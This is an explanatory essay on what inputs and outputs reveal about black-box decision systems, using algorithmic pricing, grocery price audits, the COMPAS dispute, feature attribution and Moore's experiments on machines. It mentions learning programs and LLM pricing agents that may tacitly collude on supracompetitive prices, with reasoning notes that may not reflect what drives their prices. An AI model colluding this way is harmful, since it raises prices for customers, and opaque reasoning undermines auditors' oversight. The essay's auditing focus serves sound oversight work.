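# What inputs and outputs can reveal about a black-box decision system's reasons

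## What would count as knowing a decision system's reasons?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose internal workings are hidden from that observer. Much of the software that makes decisions for banks, employers and shops is a black box to the people those decisions affect. A loan applicant knows what she typed into the form and that the bank turned her down, but she cannot find out what happened in between. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that this kind of opacity is relative to a person. The bank's engineers see more than the applicant does. But machine learning derives a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. If the bank's software was made this way, the engineers did not choose the numerical values inside it, and they may be unable to say how those values combine to produce a refusal.

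Pricing software raises the same difficulty in competition law. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors once both had adopted pricing software. The concern is that sellers using such software may collude, either explicitly, by agreeing on a price, or tacitly, by reacting to one another in ways that sustain a supracompetitive price without any agreement. A supracompetitive price is one above the level that one-shot competition would produce, where sellers set prices once and have no later chance to react. The rise in margins is consistent with tacit collusion, but also with other explanations. Regulators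 and courts would like to know which explanation is true and whether anyone intended the result.

### Four meanings of "its reasons"

Suppose the loan applicant asks why the bank's software refused her. She might want to know which information mattered. The output has an *input dependence* on postcode if changing only the postcode on her form would have changed the decision. She might also want to know the *response rule*, the full mapping from inputs to outputs. From it she could learn which postcodes count against an applicant, by how much, and at what income they stop mattering.

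The *mechanism* is the internal process that produces the response rule. A list of excluded districts could produce the refusals, and so could a neural network that estimates house values. If the two gave the same answer on every possible form, no one could tell them apart by submitting forms. The *purpose* is the outcome that a system, or the firm using it, acts to bring about. The bank may want to avoid bad debts, or it may want to keep a certain group of people off its books. Intent is the kind of purpose that matters for responsibility, and it is usually what an accuser means when she demands the reasons.

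Zednik draws a similar set of distinctions, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr, between questions about what a system does, why it does it, how, and where. "What" questions concern the function from inputs to outputs, which is the response rule. "How" and "where" questions concern the inner process and the parts that carry it out, which belong to the mechanism. His "why" questions are narrower than questions about purpose, because they concern only which regularity in the surroundings the system's behaviour tracks. His example is an old and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting the pictures by weather. This finding reveals something important about the information behind the output, but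 it doesn't change the network's purpose, which was to detect tanks for the army.

### Two sellers and three prices

A small example helps distinguish the four meanings. Two firms sell similar products. Each period, each firm sets a low (L), middle (M) or high (H) price, seeing only both firms' prices from the previous period. There are nine possible pairs of previous prices, so a pricing rule is a table that lists one price for each pair. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) analyses a game of this size, in which L is the competitive price, H is the price a monopolist would choose, and M is halfway between.

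Here are three rules a seller might follow. None of them uses the seller's own last price, so three rows are enough to show all nine entries.

| Rival's last price | Always H | Match the rival | Drop to L if the rival was below H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | H |
| M | H | M | L |
| L | H | L | L |

The name "drop-to-L rule" describes only what the rule does. Calling it a "punishing rule", as the last column might suggest, would assume its purpose. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) wrote a rule of the same shape by hand, for a larger market, to check that a simple table of prices could represent such a rule.

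As long as both sellers charge H, all three rules give H, so a record of those prices, however long, reveals only one of the nine entries. Economists call situations that arise in normal play "on-path" and situations that arise only if someone departs from it "off-path". The three rules differ off-path. If the rival drops to M, for example, the first rule gives H, the matching rule gives M, and the drop-to-L rule gives L.

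That one departure shows the difference between knowing that an input matters and knowing the response rule. An investigator who learned only that the seller's price depends on the rival's last price could rule out "always H", but would not know the direction or size of the seller's reaction, including whether it follows price cuts or undercuts them.

The mechanism is even harder to infer, because different mechanisms can fill the table in the same way. A line of code that copies the rival's last price would implement the matching rule, as would a stored list of nine entries or a language model (a program that generates text) instructed to match the rival's last price, provided that the model always complied.

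Suppose the investigator knows every entry in the matching table for certain. The table still doesn't show why the seller matches its rival's prices, because two different purposes would produce the same nine entries. The seller may want to keep its customers without giving up margin unnecessarily, so it lowers its price when the rival does and raises it again when the rival's price goes back up. Or it may want to teach the rival that price cuts are unprofitable.

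In the standard market described below, each seller earns about 0.337 a period when both charge H. If a rival cuts to M for one period, it earns 0.410 in that period. In the next period, the rival returns to H but the matching seller drops to M, so the rival earns only 0.220. Both then charge H again. The rival gains about 0.07 from the cut and then loses about 0.12. The matching rule therefore makes such a cut unprofitable even if the seller who uses it has never thought about deterrence. Saying that the rule discourages cuts is a weaker claim than saying that the seller uses it for that purpose.

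People make the same distinction in ordinary life. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys his neighbour Alice's car in the process. Bob knew the car would burn, but he lit the fire for the money and would not have lit it if the money had come to him anyway. The intended outcome differs from the side effect in how it bears on what Bob would have done in other circumstances, which someone who saw only the fire could not observe.

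### Causes, reasons, and whose purpose

Every output has a cause, but that cause need not be a reason for which the system produced it. Suppose a data feed fails, and a pricing program reads the missing price as zero and cuts its own price to L. The failed feed completely explains the cut, but nobody cut the price *for the reason that* the feed had failed.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. Normative reasons favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer. Motivating reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, are those that the agent takes to favour her action and that guide her in acting. Whether a firm *ought* to match its rival's prices is a question about normative reasons, and it can be raised without studying inputs and outputs. An investigator who asks why the price fell wants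 either a cause or a motivating reason, and the two call for different evidence. The rival's move to M caused the copying program to output M, but it is hard to see what in that single line of code could have taken the move to favour anything.

The case is less clear for systems that learn or that write out their deliberations in English. Ward and colleagues think intention can be defined precisely enough to test for it in such systems, but they grant that ascribing intent to them is contentious and that no theory of intention is generally accepted. For now, it is enough that knowing the response rule does not settle the question.

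A firm's managers have motivating reasons in the ordinary sense, and their purpose can differ from the program's. Bichler and colleagues mention a British case in which poster retailers formed a cartel and used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. The purpose there was the retailers', and the software could have been as simple as the matching rule. Suppose instead that a firm installs a learning program, tells it to earn as much as possible over the long run, and gives no thought to the rival's program. If prices end up high, the managers did not plan it, and whether the program aimed at anything beyond maximising its earnings remains contentious.

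Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to query a system freely, but concede that such an audit cannot reveal what the system's developers intended. They add that much of American law considers intent in deciding who is culpable. A finding about an algorithm's reasons is therefore never by itself a finding about the firm's, though the word "reasons" makes the two easy to confuse.

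### The standard simulated market

Most of the experimental evidence on learned pricing comes from one artificial market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the common test bed. It is the three-price example on a larger scale. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, set prices at the same moment, over and over. Customers divide between the two products and the option of buying neither, according to a formula known as logit demand. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

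q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Here a stands for the quality of the products, a₀ for the appeal of buying neither, and μ for how different the two products seem to customers; the usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. A seller that raises its price loses some of its customers but never all of them at once.

The two benchmarks are the competitive price, about 1.47, and the monopoly price, about 1.92. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. This price is well above cost because the products differ, which gives each seller some market power even under full competition. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' combined profit. The sellers choose from a grid of 15 prices ranging from 1.43 to 1.97, slightly beyond both benchmarks. Each seller sees both prices from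 the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, or states, and a pricing rule is now a table of 225 entries instead of nine.

In most of these experiments the sellers are programs that use Q-learning, a method of trial and error. The program keeps a second, larger table, with a row for every state and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run payoff from charging that price in that state: this period's profit plus everything that follows, with later profits discounted. After each period the program revises the one cell it has just used:

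new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state's row)

The learning rate α, often 0.15, sets how far one experience can shift the estimate. The discount factor δ, usually 0.95, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that in the three-price game the cell for charging M after both sellers charged H holds 6.00. The program tries M, earns 0.410, and reaches a state whose best cell holds 6.20. The first cell's value rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.410 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.05. The table holds numbers, none of which represents a rival or a threat as such, and the pricing rule is to choose the column with the highest number in each row.

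A program that always took the highest number would never learn about the other columns, so Q-learning mixes in random prices, very many at first and fewer over time. At the rate of decline that Calvano and colleagues use for their detailed analysis, the program still picks about two thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 periods and under 2% after a million. Learning is slow because each period updates only one of 3,375 cells. It is also not guaranteed to succeed, because the rival is learning at the same time and the best strategy keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues count a run as settled when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all of their runs settled, typically after several hundred thousand to a few million periods.

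Once a run has settled, researchers can switch off both the learning and the random prices. This leaves a frozen policy, a pricing rule that an investigator can test repeatedly without altering it. But a program in a real shop may go on learning, and then a test of the frozen copy describes the program only as it was on the day it was copied.

To express how high the prices end up, researchers use a collusion index, on which 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 the monopoly benchmark. The index comes in two versions, and papers do not always use the same one. Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits:

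(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use prices instead of profits. The two versions give the same values at the ends of the scale but different values in the middle. When both sellers charge M in the three-price game, the price version gives 0.5 by construction, while Eschenbaum and Meylahn report 0.70 for the profit version. The values differ because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price. Profit per seller is 0.223 at L, 0.304 at M and 0.337 at H.

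Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report an average index of 0.67 for their Q-learning sellers, and Calvano and colleagues report 0.85 for theirs. Most of the gap arises because the first index uses prices and the second uses profits. Two sellers who steadily charged the price that corresponds to 0.67 on the price scale would score about 0.87 on the profit scale.

Both versions measure only outcomes. Two sellers that follow the "always H" rule score a perfect 1 on either scale without reacting to each other. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues do not equate collusion with high prices. They say collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, a rule that keeps prices high by responding to departures with low prices, which makes departing unprofitable. Researchers now dispute whether Q-learning programs learn such a scheme, and no value of the index could settle the dispute.

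### What an investigator may have to work with

Evidence about a pricing system comes in several kinds, and an investigator seldom has all of them.

- Price records are the easiest to get. They trace a single path through the sellers' rules, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn put it, and leave out how either seller would have responded in situations that never came up.

- Queries let the investigator choose the situation. She feeds a frozen policy a pair of past prices, notes the price it returns, and fills in the table entry by entry: nine queries for a rule in the small example, 225 in the standard market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn add the practical warning that an authority must verify that the policy it queried is the one at work in the market.

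- Reasoning text exists when the seller is a language model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran such models in the standard market, with the same two benchmarks. In every period each model wrote out its reasoning and a set of plans, and it received its own plans back in the period after. An investigator can read these notes. Whether they match what actually drives the prices is a separate matter.

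- Internals are the numbers inside the program. For a Q-learning seller these are the 3,375 cells, and they hold something that queries miss. Two programs may prefer the same price in every state, and so follow the same response rule, although in one of them the preferred price leads by a wide margin and in the other by a hair. If learning resumed, the second might soon change its prices. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the internals to being allowed to inspect every component as well.

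- Training data and the training procedure show where a rule came from. Neither determines the result, since, as Cen and Alur stress, the same data or the same procedure can lead to many different models. What the procedure does contain is the target that the developers set. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 a formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emotional "reactions" to a post five times the weight of "likes". The effect was to amplify emotional content, which the company had not intended. An auditor with the formula in hand could have asked about that weight before the effects appeared.

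- Company documents, such as e-mails, design notes and contracts with a software supplier, bear most directly on what the firm wanted. They are weaker evidence of what its software does. A manager can write in good faith that the new program "just keeps us competitive" while the program drops to L every time the rival trims its price.

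## Can an outsider establish which information a system responds to?

An investigator can test whether a pricing program uses a rival's last price by running it twice and changing only that price. If the output changes, the program responds to the rival's price. Knowing this can matter even if the investigator learns nothing more about the response, for instance when a court asks whether a program draws on data pooled from competing firms.

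### Changing one input at a time

If a frozen policy in the three-price game returns H when both sellers last charged H, and M when the seller charged H and the rival charged M, then the policy must depend on the rival's price, because nothing else differed between the two queries. Cen and Alur say that one of the main reasons to let auditors query a system is that they can attribute what they find to the system itself, whereas other kinds of evidence are less conclusive.

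Unchanged outputs prove much less. Suppose the policy returns H whatever the rival's last price was, as long as the seller's own last price was H. It might still respond to the rival's price when the seller's own last price was M. To establish that the policy never responds to the rival's price, the investigator has to query all nine pairs of past prices, which is easy. But a commercial program may read prices to the cent, stock levels and the time of day, and then no list of tests covers every case. Even after ten thousand identical outputs, the program might still respond to the rival's price when it falls below 1.50, or only on Sundays. The investigator can report only that she found no dependence in the situations she tried.

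If the system isn't frozen, a changed output may not be due to the changed input. Random exploration can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and learning can change the program between queries. An outsider testing a live system should therefore repeat the same query several times to see how much the output varies, then test whether changing the input makes a difference beyond that variation.

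### A field audit of grocery prices

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) shows how much an outsider can learn about a live system. The advocacy group worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to test Instacart, an American platform for ordering groceries from local shops. In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data.

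About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The item, the shop and the time were the same for everyone, so something that varied from shopper to shopper must have caused the differences.

Two shoppers differ in many ways at once, so comparing their prices does not isolate the effect of any one fact about them. The researchers compared average prices between groups and ran regressions on age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart. The differences between groups were small and not statistically meaningful. In one test the participants sat in the same conference room, which removed location as an explanation, and prices still varied as they had in the online tests.

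Instacart's own account fits these results. In *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries*, Jacobs quotes the company as calling the tests "limited, short-term, and randomized". If prices were assigned at random, comparing one young shopper with one old shopper would often have shown a price difference unrelated to age. But the audit doesn't prove that the assignment was random. The sample was modest and unrepresentative, and comparing group averages can miss a rule that raises prices for one combination of traits and lowers them for another. Groundwork Collaborative also cites company material that describes the pricing software as able to take account of age and household income, but there is no sign in the data that Instacart used this capability in these tests.

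A better test would have used pairs of accounts that differed in a single recorded trait, along with identical pairs to measure random variation. It may be too late to run such a test on this programme, because Instacart said in December 2025 that it was ending the programme (Fortune, 2025).

### What price records can show

Often an investigator cannot choose the inputs and has only a record of what happened. If two sellers' prices rise and fall together, one seller's pricing program may be reading the other's prices, or both may be responding to a change in the wholesale price or in demand. The prices would also move together if both sellers matched Amazon's price, even if neither program saw the other's.

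Timing can help to separate these explanations, and the usual tool is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other series beyond what that series' own past already provides. For a seller's price p and a rival's price r, the simplest version fits

pₜ = a + b × pₜ₋₁ + c × rₜ₋₁ + error

and tests whether c differs from zero. In practice the equation usually includes several past periods and whatever else the investigator has measured. Researchers have applied the same idea to networks of language-model agents.

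Despite its name, the test shows whether one series helps to predict another. To infer causation from the result, the investigator must assume that no omitted factor drives both series. Suppose two petrol stations buy from the same wholesaler, and one passes on cost changes a day sooner than the other. Its price will help to predict the slower station's price, even if the slower station's manager never checks it. If the investigator has the wholesale price, adding it to the equation may remove the false link. She must also assume that the relationship stayed stable over the period, and that the data were recorded often enough to show which series changed first. Daily prices, for example, won't show the order of two changes made within an hour of each other.

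The test can also miss a real dependence. If two sellers follow the matching rule and have always charged H, their prices never vary, so the rival's price doesn't help predict a seller's own.

The form of the equation matters too. Suppose a seller follows a "reset rule": it charges H after the rival's H, M after its M, and H again after its L. Put the three prices on a scale where L is 0, M is 0.5 and H is 1. If the rival picks its prices at random and equally often, the coefficient c in a long record will be zero. The seller charges 1 after L, 0.5 after M and 1 after H, so the best straight line is flat. Yet the rival's last price completely determines the seller's price. An investigator who allowed a separate value for each of the rival's prices would see the dependence.

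### Finding algorithmic sellers on Amazon

Records can still support a fairly strong case if they are used carefully. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) investigated which Amazon sellers let software set their prices. They collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015.

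They reasoned that a pricing program would probably set its price relative to someone else's. For each seller and product, they compared the seller's price over time with three possible targets: the lowest price, the second-lowest price, and Amazon's own price. They excluded the seller's own offer from the targets, since otherwise the cheapest seller would have matched itself. They required a Spearman's rank correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 means that both series rank the moments in the same order from cheapest to most expensive. They also required at least 20 price changes, because a seller who changes price only a few times can match a target by coincidence.

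This procedure flagged 543 sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. With a threshold of ten changes, it would have flagged 918. The researchers had no independent list of sellers who used software, so they could not tell how many of the 543 did. They call these sellers "likely" algorithmic, which seems fair, because a person could follow a competitor's prices by hand but probably not through hundreds of changes.

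Identifying which price a flagged seller was following is harder. Of the 543 sellers, 426 tracked the lowest price and 425 the second-lowest, so many must have tracked both. The two prices often move together, and Amazon is sometimes the cheapest seller. A controlled experiment could have separated these targets by listing a product, cutting its price at a chosen moment, and observing which sellers followed. Chen and colleagues did open a seller account and change prices at set times, but they were checking whether brief flickers in the displayed prices were real.

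The same study contains a good example of a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one. Amazon chooses one seller's offer as the default on each product page, in what it calls the Buy Box. The researchers trained a model to predict the winner from seven features. With many sellers competing, it was right 75 to 85% of the time, against 50 to 60% for guessing the cheapest. The model gave a weight of 0.10 to whether the seller was Amazon. The researchers warn against concluding from this that Amazon's algorithm favours Amazon. Amazon says the algorithm also uses information such as sales volume, which the researchers couldn't measure. If Amazon does well on those measures, being Amazon will predict success even if the algorithm doesn't use the seller's identity.

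### The dispute over a risk score

A better-known dispute, over COMPAS, involved both proxies and assumptions about the form of the scoring rule. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica ran a regression on scores and records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raised a person's score after allowing for criminal history, age and sex. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reran the analysis on slightly modified data and also found a large race coefficient. They rejected ProPublica's conclusion because, they argued, the regression assumed that the score falls linearly with age.

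They tested that assumption by plotting scores against age. According to the documentation, the score adds up several components, of which only the defendant's age and age at first arrest can lower it. At any given age, then, the lowest possible score should belong to someone with no criminal history who has just been arrested for the first time. If the score were linear in age, the lower edge of the plot would be straight, but it was curved. They estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

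Fitting a straight line to a curve like this can produce a race effect that isn't there. On the estimated curve, age contributes about −1.30 at 20, −2.24 at 40 and −2.80 at 60. A straight line from the first point to the last would predict −2.05 at 40, about 0.19 too high. A line fitted to everyone would tend to be too high in the middle and too low at the ends. In the Broward data, African-American defendants were more often young, so their scores would tend to lie above the line. A regression that includes race can attribute that gap to race even if the program used only age. Sorting people into a few broad age bands would leave some of the same error, since scores also change within a band.

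Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.524 with random forests and by similarly small amounts with three other methods. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues state that their argument assumes the components are added together, and that for most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every component. They could check this only in part, because they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on drug use. Only the company could confirm the reconstruction. Even if adding a variable barely improves prediction, the system may still use it, because other variables may already carry the same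 information. For each model they built with race, Rudin and colleagues found one without it that was almost as accurate. An outsider can't tell from the records which of two such models resembles COMPAS. Their paper is therefore stronger as an objection to ProPublica's inference than as proof that race has no influence.

In this dispute, a claim about what information the system uses rested on an assumption about how it uses other information. The reset rule shows the opposite error, in which assuming the wrong equation hides a real dependence. Controlled queries avoid both errors because they don't require an equation. Someone with access to COMPAS could submit the same questionnaire twice with one answer changed, but would still have to decide which answers to test. For example, the questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. A score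 could respond to that answer, and so differ on average between racial groups, without having race as an input.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

When a system has many inputs, investigators often use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to a particular output. One of the most popular methods is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's earnings among its members that comes from game theory.

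1. Choose the case to explain and a baseline to compare it with.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs, one at a time, to their values in the case. Note how much the output changes at each switch.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes that belong to each input.

Suppose the matching rule's prices are coded as 0 for L, 0.5 for M and 1 for H. At the baseline, both sellers last charged H and the output is 1. In the case to explain, both last charged M. In either order, switching the seller's own price from H to M changes nothing, and switching the rival's price from H to M lowers the output by 0.5. The rival's price therefore scores −0.5 and the seller's own price 0.

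The averaging matters when the output depends on a combination of inputs. If a rule charges L only when *both* sellers last charged M, and H otherwise, then whichever input switches second causes the whole drop of 1. Each input therefore scores −0.5 when averaged over the two orders.

For a model f with p inputs, a case x and a baseline case X, the score of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(x on S and j, X elsewhere) − f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]

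where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before j. In practice SHAP averages the result over many baseline cases, usually drawn from the training data, and estimates the sum from a sample, because the number of sets doubles with each extra input.

Like the matching rule, the reset rule responds to M with M, but it responds to L with H. The baseline is again H for both sellers. Neither rule uses the seller's own price, so the rival's price gets the whole score under both.

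| Rival's last price | Score under the matching rule | Score under the reset rule |
|---|---|---|
| M | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| L | −1 | 0 |

An investigator who asked only for an explanation of the price at M would get the same scores from both rules, though the rules respond in opposite ways if the rival cuts further. The reset rule's score of zero at L is also misleading. The score is zero because the rule gives the same output after L as at the baseline, but the rival's price still matters. If the rival had charged M instead of L, the seller would have charged M instead of H. With M as the baseline, the score at L would be +0.5.

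A nonzero score is better evidence, because every difference in the formula compares two cases in which only input j differs. If the exact score isn't zero, at least one of those changes in j must have altered the output. This doesn't hold for a variant of SHAP that fills in the remaining inputs with values that typically accompany the known ones, which can give a large score to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use.

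### An impossibility theorem

The two pricing rules illustrate a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider attribution methods that meet two conditions. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both conditions are met by SHAP and by Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

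People use such scores to answer questions about how a model behaves near a case. Does the output respond to small changes in this input? Would raising the input push the output up or down? A refused loan applicant who wonders whether to change something on her form is asking the second of these. The theorem applies to any test that answers such a question from the scores alone. Let sensitivity be the test's chance of detecting the behaviour in the worst case, across all the models that have it, and specificity its worst-case chance of correctly giving the all-clear. Then

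specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test is guaranteed to detect that a model responds to a piece of information at least 90% of the time, however difficult the model is to test, it can be guaranteed to correctly identify a model that doesn't respond at most 10% of the time. Random guessing can reach the same limit.

A pricing example shows the idea of the proof. Three sellers each match a rival's price when it is 1.70 or 1.92. If the rival moves slightly away from 1.70, one seller follows it, one moves in the opposite direction, and one keeps its price the same. With 1.92 as the baseline, completeness requires all three to have the same score, 1.70 − 1.92 = −0.22. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the case can always be combined with any score, by changing the model further away, where some of the baseline lies, until its average output there produces that score. Two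 models with opposite behaviour near the case can therefore share a score, and no test based only on the score can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to vary in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It doesn't apply if the investigator knows that the model is linear, in which case the scores recover its behaviour exactly. It concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores do better on models that people actually train.

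The researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used the scores to answer both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that consider only small changes to a case, such as the model's gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

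Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. They can guarantee a detection rate if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the inputs change. A response of a given size must then extend over some minimum range of inputs, so each random query has at least some chance c of finding it, and the chance that n queries all miss it is at most (1 − c)ⁿ. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together.

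A learned pricing table has no built-in limit on how much the price can change between neighbouring rows, because Q-learning can put a high price in one row and a low price in the next. An investigator can query every row if there are only 225. But if the program takes prices to the cent, stock levels and the time of day as inputs, there are too many combinations to test, and she needs some other reason to believe that its prices don't jump between the points she has tested.

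## Can inputs and outputs show how the system responds?

Each of the nine entries in a three-price rule can be L, M or H, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rules. If the records show both sellers charging H in every period, an investigator learns only one entry, the response to H, H. The other eight could be anything, so 3⁸ = 6,561 rules fit the records. These include "always H", the matching rule and the drop-to-L rule.

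In the standard market, with 15 prices and 225 states, there are 15²²⁵ possible rules, or about 4 × 10²⁶⁴. A record of one unchanging pair of prices reduces that number by a factor of 15.

### Why steady prices reveal so little

The number of different situations in a record matters more than its length. A record that covers three of the nine states is consistent with 729 rules, while one that covers eight is consistent with only three.

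Waiting for new situations doesn't help if both sellers' rules are fixed and have no randomness, because each pair of prices then always leads to the same next pair. There are only nine pairs, so after at most nine periods the prices must return to an earlier pair and then repeat the same loop. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 60% of their 1,024 trained pairs of sellers settled on constant prices and the rest cycled. A cycle through four pairs of prices reveals four entries in each seller's table.

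Accidents can reveal more. If a clerk mistypes one seller's price as M, the record shows how the other seller responds to M, and perhaps a few more entries as prices settle. Methods that audit sellers from price data alone also need varied prices. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), an earlier method of this kind could handle only sellers that had some chance of charging every price.

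About 43 million (6,561²) pairs of rules fit a steady record at H, H. An investigator could rule out most of them by assuming that the sellers are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could earn more by switching to another rule while its rival's stayed the same. Eschenbaum and Meylahn list all 101 equilibria that arise in the three-price game at any discount factor. Of these, 25 lead to H, H from every starting point. Judging by the averages they report, roughly 25 more stay at H, H once play is there, but lead to lower prices from most other starting points.

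This large reduction comes from the assumption, not from the record. For example, "Always H" drops out because a rival could profit by undercutting it, but the record does not rule out that the seller is making that mistake. Learning programs often make such mistakes. In all but one of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, at least one seller could have earned more with a different rule. Theory also does not point to a single kind of rule behind high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which learned behaviour can rest on "naive collusion", on grim triggers (rules that answer a departure with permanently low prices) or on "increasing strategies".

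To find out what a seller would do off-path, someone has to put the program in an off-path situation and see what it does.

### What Moore proved about experiments on machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and observing its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output and, together with the input, the next state. A pricing program fits this description if its inputs are the rival's prices, its output is its own price, and its internal state is whatever data it has stored.

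Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, other machines would have produced the same outputs, although some further experiment would tell them apart. For example, if an investigator tests a matching seller for 1,000 periods, a program that matches for 1,000 periods and then charges H forever would have produced the same outputs. That program needs extra internal states to count the periods, but the theorem puts no limit on how many states the other machine may have.

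If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, she can rule out programs that need more. Moore showed that a long enough experiment can then identify the machine, provided that it can get from any state to any other and no two of its states behave alike. The experiment identifies the pattern of states and transitions, but not the code or circuits that produce it.

The condition that every state be reachable from every other matters for pricing. A seller might charge H until its rival first goes below H, and then charge L forever. An investigator who tests this seller with a cut to M will see L from then on, so she can't learn whether a cut to L would have had the same effect. She can avoid this problem if she has a frozen copy of the seller's system that she can restart.

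Even with a known limit on the number of states, the experiment may take too long to be practical. A program might match its rival except after one particular sequence of ten rival prices, when it drops to L. Tracking that sequence takes only a few extra states, but there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten prices, and the program would behave like an ordinary matching seller in all but one of them.

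The limit also has to come from outside the experiment, because by Moore's theorem no amount of testing can establish it. It might come from technical documents, or from a rule that requires firms to disclose what their programs read and store.

### Memory, randomness and continued learning

Real pricing programs can break Moore's conditions in several ways. The investigator may not know how far back a program looks. Suppose a seller matches a single cut to M but drops to L if the rival charges M twice running. If she restarts the program before each test and shows it only one period of prices, it will look exactly like a matching seller. When n firms choose among m prices and each program uses the last l periods, Eschenbaum and Meylahn count m^(nl) states. For two firms the number grows quickly:

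| Periods remembered | 3 prices | 15 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 225 |
| 2 | 81 | 50,625 |
| 3 | 729 | 11,390,625 |

They point out that the learning programs couldn't manage tables of this size either, so a commercial program would probably condense the past into a few summary figures. The audit would then be feasible again if the firm disclosed what the figures were.

One query per state is no longer enough if the seller responds randomly. If a seller answers H with M one time in a hundred, 300 queries in that state still have about a 5% chance of never showing that response. Testing each state 300 times takes 2,700 queries in the small game and 67,500 in the standard market.

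A system that keeps learning is harder to test. The internal state of a Q-learning seller includes all 3,375 cells of its table, which change as it plays, so there is no useful limit on the number of states. The live program also learns from the test itself. If the investigator cuts the rival's price, the seller may respond differently to the same cut next time. Testing a frozen copy avoids this but leaves out whatever the program learns later.

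### Drawing the strategy graph

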